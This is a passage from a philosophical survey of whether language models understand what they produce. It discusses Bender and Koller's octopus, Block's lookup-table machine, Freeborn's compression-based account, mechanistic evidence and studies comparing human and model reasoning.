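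Experiments with a known training distribution test the claim more directly. Li and Webb's networks with large vocabularies solved items that had probability zero in training, and Voigt and colleagues' models wrote some correct programs for curves outside the region they had trained on. Both studies also found failures outside the training distribution. How well a model extrapolates seems to depend on the task and the variety of the training data, which does not fit the idea that the design of language models sets a fixed boundary.

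The condition about later information is sounder. A model can in principle derive a theorem by reasoning alone, because the axioms are in the training text, but the resistance of a particular circuit does not follow from anything in the text, so someone has to measure it. The same limit applies to people, and it applies to a model only while the model cannot make observations. In ARC-AGI-3, models get the missing information from their own moves, and in Wiemann and colleagues' simulated worlds they had to get it from their own experiments.

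## Whether learning from frequencies can amount to understanding

One can accept that models have proved new theorems and still deny that they understand any mathematics. A pocket calculator gives correct answers to sums its owner has never seen, and hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. Critics have argued that neural networks also lack understanding, based on what training rewards, what the training text contains and how a machine might produce its answers.

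### The argument from the objective

The simplest argument starts from the loss:

1. Training rewards a network only for matching the frequencies in its data.
2. A system can learn only what its training rewards.
3. Understanding takes more than matching frequencies.

Therefore, such training cannot produce understanding.

The description of training is accurate for base models, although reinforcement learning later rewards correct answers whatever their frequency. The premise that a system can learn only what its training rewards is weak. Cross-entropy depends only on a network's outputs, not on how the network calculates them. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained only to match the answers in clock arithmetic, but it learned to calculate them by adding angles. Natural selection similarly favours only traits that help organisms leave more descendants, yet it produced people who can do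 geometry.

A defender of the view that networks only match frequencies could define "matching frequencies" broadly enough to include any method that gives the right probabilities. The view would then be true, but it would no longer be clear that understanding requires anything more, because someone who understands addition also matches the frequencies of correct sums.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. If two functions fit the training data equally well, the loss gives no reason to prefer the one that follows the rule. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network to repeat the number it received, using only even numbers. The network coped with nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so the training examples fit both copying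 the last digit and always writing 0. Most people would copy it, but the data do not favour that choice. The networks that predicted orbits faced a similar ambiguity, since ellipses and forces gave the same positions.

Freeborn gives three reasons why networks often learn a patchwork of local patterns rather than a general rule. A network flexible enough to learn the rule can also fit the data without it. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may reach a patchwork first. And once the loss is low, there is little pressure on the network to reorganise. Weight decay added that pressure in modular addition, and a larger vocabulary of symbols had a similar effect in the ABA and ABB experiment. Whether a network learns a rule therefore depends on the data, the design and the other pressures in training, as well as the objective.

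### The octopus

A different argument concerns the training text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, call the observable side of language its form, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can intend to convey with it. To understand *e* is to work out *i*, which usually concerns something outside language. Their argument is then:

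1. Meaning connects form with something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Nobody can learn a connection from data about one side of it.

Therefore, a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies so well that it eventually cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes smoothly. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so it can only send the sort of praise that B used to send after similar messages. Later, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus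 does not know what to say. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller expected any system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That prediction has fared badly, and the ABA and ABB experiment helps explain why. The network could handle sequences that had probability zero in training, so it didn't need a stored reply for every input. The octopus also heard only two people, whereas a language model's training text contains a great deal about bears and sticks.

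In Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, without ever seeing what they output, and then has to run one. They consider this test absurdly unfair, which is their point. They concede that real collections of code include unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, but they think a human developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret them. That help seems unnecessary, because a model can only predict the text of a unit test well if it predicts the stated result, so the ordinary loss already rewards working out what the program does. Unit tests are still only form, but they carry information about what programs do.

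### Relations among words

One reply to the octopus argument is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which text does contain. The more relations a learner knows, the fewer interpretations fit them, as modular arithmetic shows. Suppose someone learns the whole addition table for the numbers 0 to 112, with sums wrapping round at 113, written in unfamiliar symbols. They can answer every sum, but they cannot tell which symbol stands for 1, because doubling every number turns each correct sum into another correct sum. For example, 100 + 20 = 7 becomes 87 + 40 = 14. Multiplying by any number from 3 to 112 works as well. Learning the multiplication table too removes the ambiguity, because only 1 leaves every number unchanged when multiplied by it, 2 is 1 + 1, and so on.

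Neither table shows that there are three coconuts on a beach. What the tables leave out may matter little for a mathematical word, but it seems to matter more for "coconut".

The board game Othello provides a test between these extremes. Freeborn describes work by Li and colleagues, who trained a network only on lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board. A probe could read the contents of over 98% of the squares from the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity so that the probe read a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce. Vafa and colleagues found a less complete representation of the board in similar networks, but Li and colleagues' result shows that a learner can recover a good deal about a hidden situation from sequences of symbols. Bender and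 Koller could still answer that the researchers, not the network, connect this representation with an actual board and its discs.

### Images, actions and parrots

The premise that the training data contain only form is false for many current models, which also learn from captioned pictures or from the results of their own actions. Bender and Koller limit their conclusion to systems trained only to predict text, and accept that a model could learn meaning from other data to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend. A captioned photograph connects "coconut" with how coconuts look, though it shows less about why someone would mention one. An agent that runs its own programs can observe their outputs, which were missing from the Java model's training data.

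Bender and Koller also cite evidence from how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and toddlers learn more words when adults name things the toddlers are already paying attention to. This is good evidence about what children need to learn a language, but it doesn't settle what a different kind of learner can do with text containing far more words than any child hears.

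In a 2021 paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. The phrase has become shorthand for the view that these models mimic competence without grasping meaning. It implies both that models repeat what they have seen and that they mean nothing by it. The new mathematical proofs are hard to reconcile with the first claim, unless "repeating" includes combining known ideas in ways nobody had tried. They do not bear on the second claim, which needs support from the octopus argument or something like it.

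It is unclear what performance could count against the argument about meaning. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any paired examples. If such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. Alternatively, it would mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. One could say of any other success that it does not require understanding either, so the argument raises the older question of whether behaviour can ever show that a machine understands.

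### Block's machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so there are only finitely many such conversations. A vast team of programmers lists all those in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's reply, it searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The argument runs:

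1. This machine could respond sensibly to anything the judge typed.
2. It would have no intelligence of its own, because it only replays what the programmers thought of.

Therefore, the ability to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its responses.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His play looks brilliant to anyone who doesn't know he is copying.

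Two replies dispute what Block concludes from the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, asks where the table came from. Suppose that a program modelled a human mind and an automatic procedure then worked out all its replies in advance to make it faster. McDermott argues that anyone who would grant mental states to the original program should grant them to the faster version too. Block could answer that the thinking took place while the procedure was filling the table, and that the machine does none when it looks up a line.

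Even if Block is right, his argument shows only that fluent conversation cannot prove that a language model understands. It would show that the model does not understand only if the model worked like his machine, and the model is much too small for that. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences. By Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, a network with a trillion weights can store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or about one bit for every 280 possible opening sentences.

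McDermott allows messages of up to 500 characters and estimates that the judge could type more than 10³⁶⁷ different messages at each turn. The observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit of volume far smaller than an atom. Block replied to objections that his machine was too large to build by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair defence of his conclusion, but it means that the machine is no guide to how real networks work.

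A network that answers most openings sensibly must therefore use the same weights for many different inputs. It might do this with general rules, with partial patterns like those in Llama3-8B's arithmetic, or with tricks. Block suggested that a smaller list might be enough if the machine also used tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords such as "father". McDermott objects that nobody has found a short list of tricks that would work. The network is too small to store the complete list, but we can find out what it does instead only by examining it.

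### What understanding might require

Block said little about what his machine lacked, beyond a "richness" of processing that might involve abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. Freeborn offers a more definite account, which requires neither consciousness nor language. A system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains a model of the thing that is adequate for the purpose.
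2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable "bridge principles", such as a fixed assignment of symbols to numbers, connect the model with the thing.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

To distinguish tracking from memorising, Freeborn uses description length. A hypothesis *H* compresses the data *D* if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*),

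where *L*(*H*) is the length of the shortest description of the hypothesis, *L*(*D* | *H*) is what it takes to describe the data given the hypothesis, and *L*(*D*) is the length of a plain list. For addition with 113 numbers, the list has 12,769 answers of nearly seven bits each, or about 87,000 bits. The instruction "add, then subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" takes a few hundred bits and leaves nothing to list.

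Compression alone is not enough for understanding, because a network that recognises an animal by its usual background also compresses its training data. Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness, in which the answer should stay roughly the same when irrelevant details change. GPT-4 did badly on such a test in the cipher experiments, where its accuracy depended on how probable the hidden message was. Understanding comes in degrees on this account, so GPT-4 would count as understanding the cipher poorly.

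Freeborn concludes that deep networks often understand, and considers modular addition an especially clear case. Another example is less convincing. Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 weights to compute a formula that equals zero on the surface of a ring. The points where the network's output was zero formed a surface with exactly one hole, although Freeborn included no explicit information about holes in the training examples. But any surface close enough to a ring has a hole, and a separate program had to extract the surface and count its holes. Freeborn treats that program as part of the system at one point and as the investigator's tool at another. If it is only a tool, the network has not derived the number of holes and fails the fourth condition.

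Networks usually acquire what Freeborn calls a "fractured" understanding. Their internal variables seldom correspond to the natural ones, and they tend to combine many local patterns instead of a few general principles, so a small change in the input can produce a very different answer. Freeborn trained two networks on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky. The other could only adjust the features of an ellipse, and it found an eccentricity (a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn admits that how much of this success is due to the network is disputable, since its designer had supplied the ellipse.

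In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz instead sort understanding by the mechanisms that researchers find inside networks. In conceptual understanding, a model represents a thing or property as one direction in its internal space, which connects the different forms that the thing or property takes. In "state-of-the-world" understanding, the model links such concepts through facts and tracks changes, much as the taxi network tracked its position in Manhattan. In principled understanding, it replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit that connects them, as in modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz think these findings make the view that models merely imitate increasingly untenable. According to Freeborn, they also observe that a single model handles different tasks by different mechanisms, only some of which resemble understanding.

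| Account | What it requires | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Recovering what a speaker intends | What the training data contain |
| Block (on intelligence) | Sensible behaviour from the right kind of processing | How the system produces its answers |
| Freeborn | A model that tracks a property without memorising it | Changes to irrelevant details, and description length |
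| Beckmann and Queloz | Concepts, tracked facts or a compact circuit | Mechanisms inside the network |

The accounts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bender and Koller's definition hardly applies to a network that adds correctly, because the network has no speaker to interpret. Freeborn leaves language models for later work, and separates the question of whether a model understands language from the question of whether this gives it an understanding of the world. The octopus example bears on the second question, as a problem about bridge principles. Freeborn counts these as part of a system only if they operate automatically whenever the system is in use. A robot that fetches a coconut when asked has such a connection between the word and the thing, but when a chatbot writes about coconuts, its reader may be the one who makes the connection.

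### Pattern matching in people

Critics often argue that if a model solves one problem but fails another with the same structure, it has no abstract grasp of either and is only matching patterns. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether people perform consistently on such problems. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder.

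People chose correctly 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They often got the soup question wrong, but did well when told that the soup had got colder and asked where it had been. When asked whether something was still north of a person who had turned round, they were right 64% of the time for a city and 58% for a painting, even though turning round makes no difference in either case.

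The models had difficulty with many of the same questions as people. Across question types, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the preferences of gemma-4-12b, the model that matched them best. The frequencies of three-word runs and the predictions of the older GPT-2 did not account for the similarity. Carelessness does not seem to explain people's errors either. In a second group of 70 people, those who saw the same question again tended to repeat their mistakes, and some justified them.

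Studdiford and Lupyan then searched models for neurons that responded to a scenario's particular content and neurons that responded to its abstract structure. They found both, but the content-sensitive neurons contributed more to the match with people. They conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models.

The evidence for people is indirect, since nobody can switch off people's neurons in the same way, and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. The most capable models also did not answer most like people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above people, but gemma-4-12b's answers were closer to people's, even though it averaged only 61%.

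Still, the study weakens one common argument against the models. If inconsistent answers to problems with the same structure proved a lack of understanding, most people would not understand north and south. An earlier study by Lupyan found that people sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number, even though they can state the rule for even numbers. These results could mean that people understand less than they think, or that they can understand a rule and still apply it unreliably. Either way, inconsistent answers alone do not show that models lack something people have.

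### Answers that people cannot follow

Another debate concerns whether the people who receive a machine's results understand them. Writing in September 2026 about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish an answer from a solution. They hold that a solution needs a proof in both a logical and an intelligible sense. A proof in the logical sense is one that a mechanical procedure can check, and the Lean version meets that standard. A proof in the intelligible sense gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede thought it unclear at the time whether OpenAI's proof did this.

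Proving a theorem and understanding it used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without first grasping why the theorem was true. With AI, people can now have a proof without that understanding. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, the mathematician David Manderscheid gives an extreme case. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. It runs to roughly 250,000 pages, so checking it will take a while. Manderscheid expects mathematicians to know that many such results are true without knowing why, until someone simplifies the proofs and connects them with the rest of mathematics.

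A correct proof settles whether a statement is true even if nobody can follow it, so "solution" is arguably the wrong word for what is missing. Intelligible proofs are needed either way, and De Toffoli and Duede expect future systems to supply them.

Whether people can follow a proof is a separate matter from whether the machine that wrote it understands it. Nine mathematicians reduced the unit-distance proof to a few pages that other experts can read, so it meets De Toffoli and Duede's standard. Their work shows that they understood the proof, but it is not evidence that the model did, because Block's machine could also print a clear proof if its programmers had put one on the list. Conversely, a model might represent exactly why a theorem holds and still write 250,000 pages that nobody can follow.
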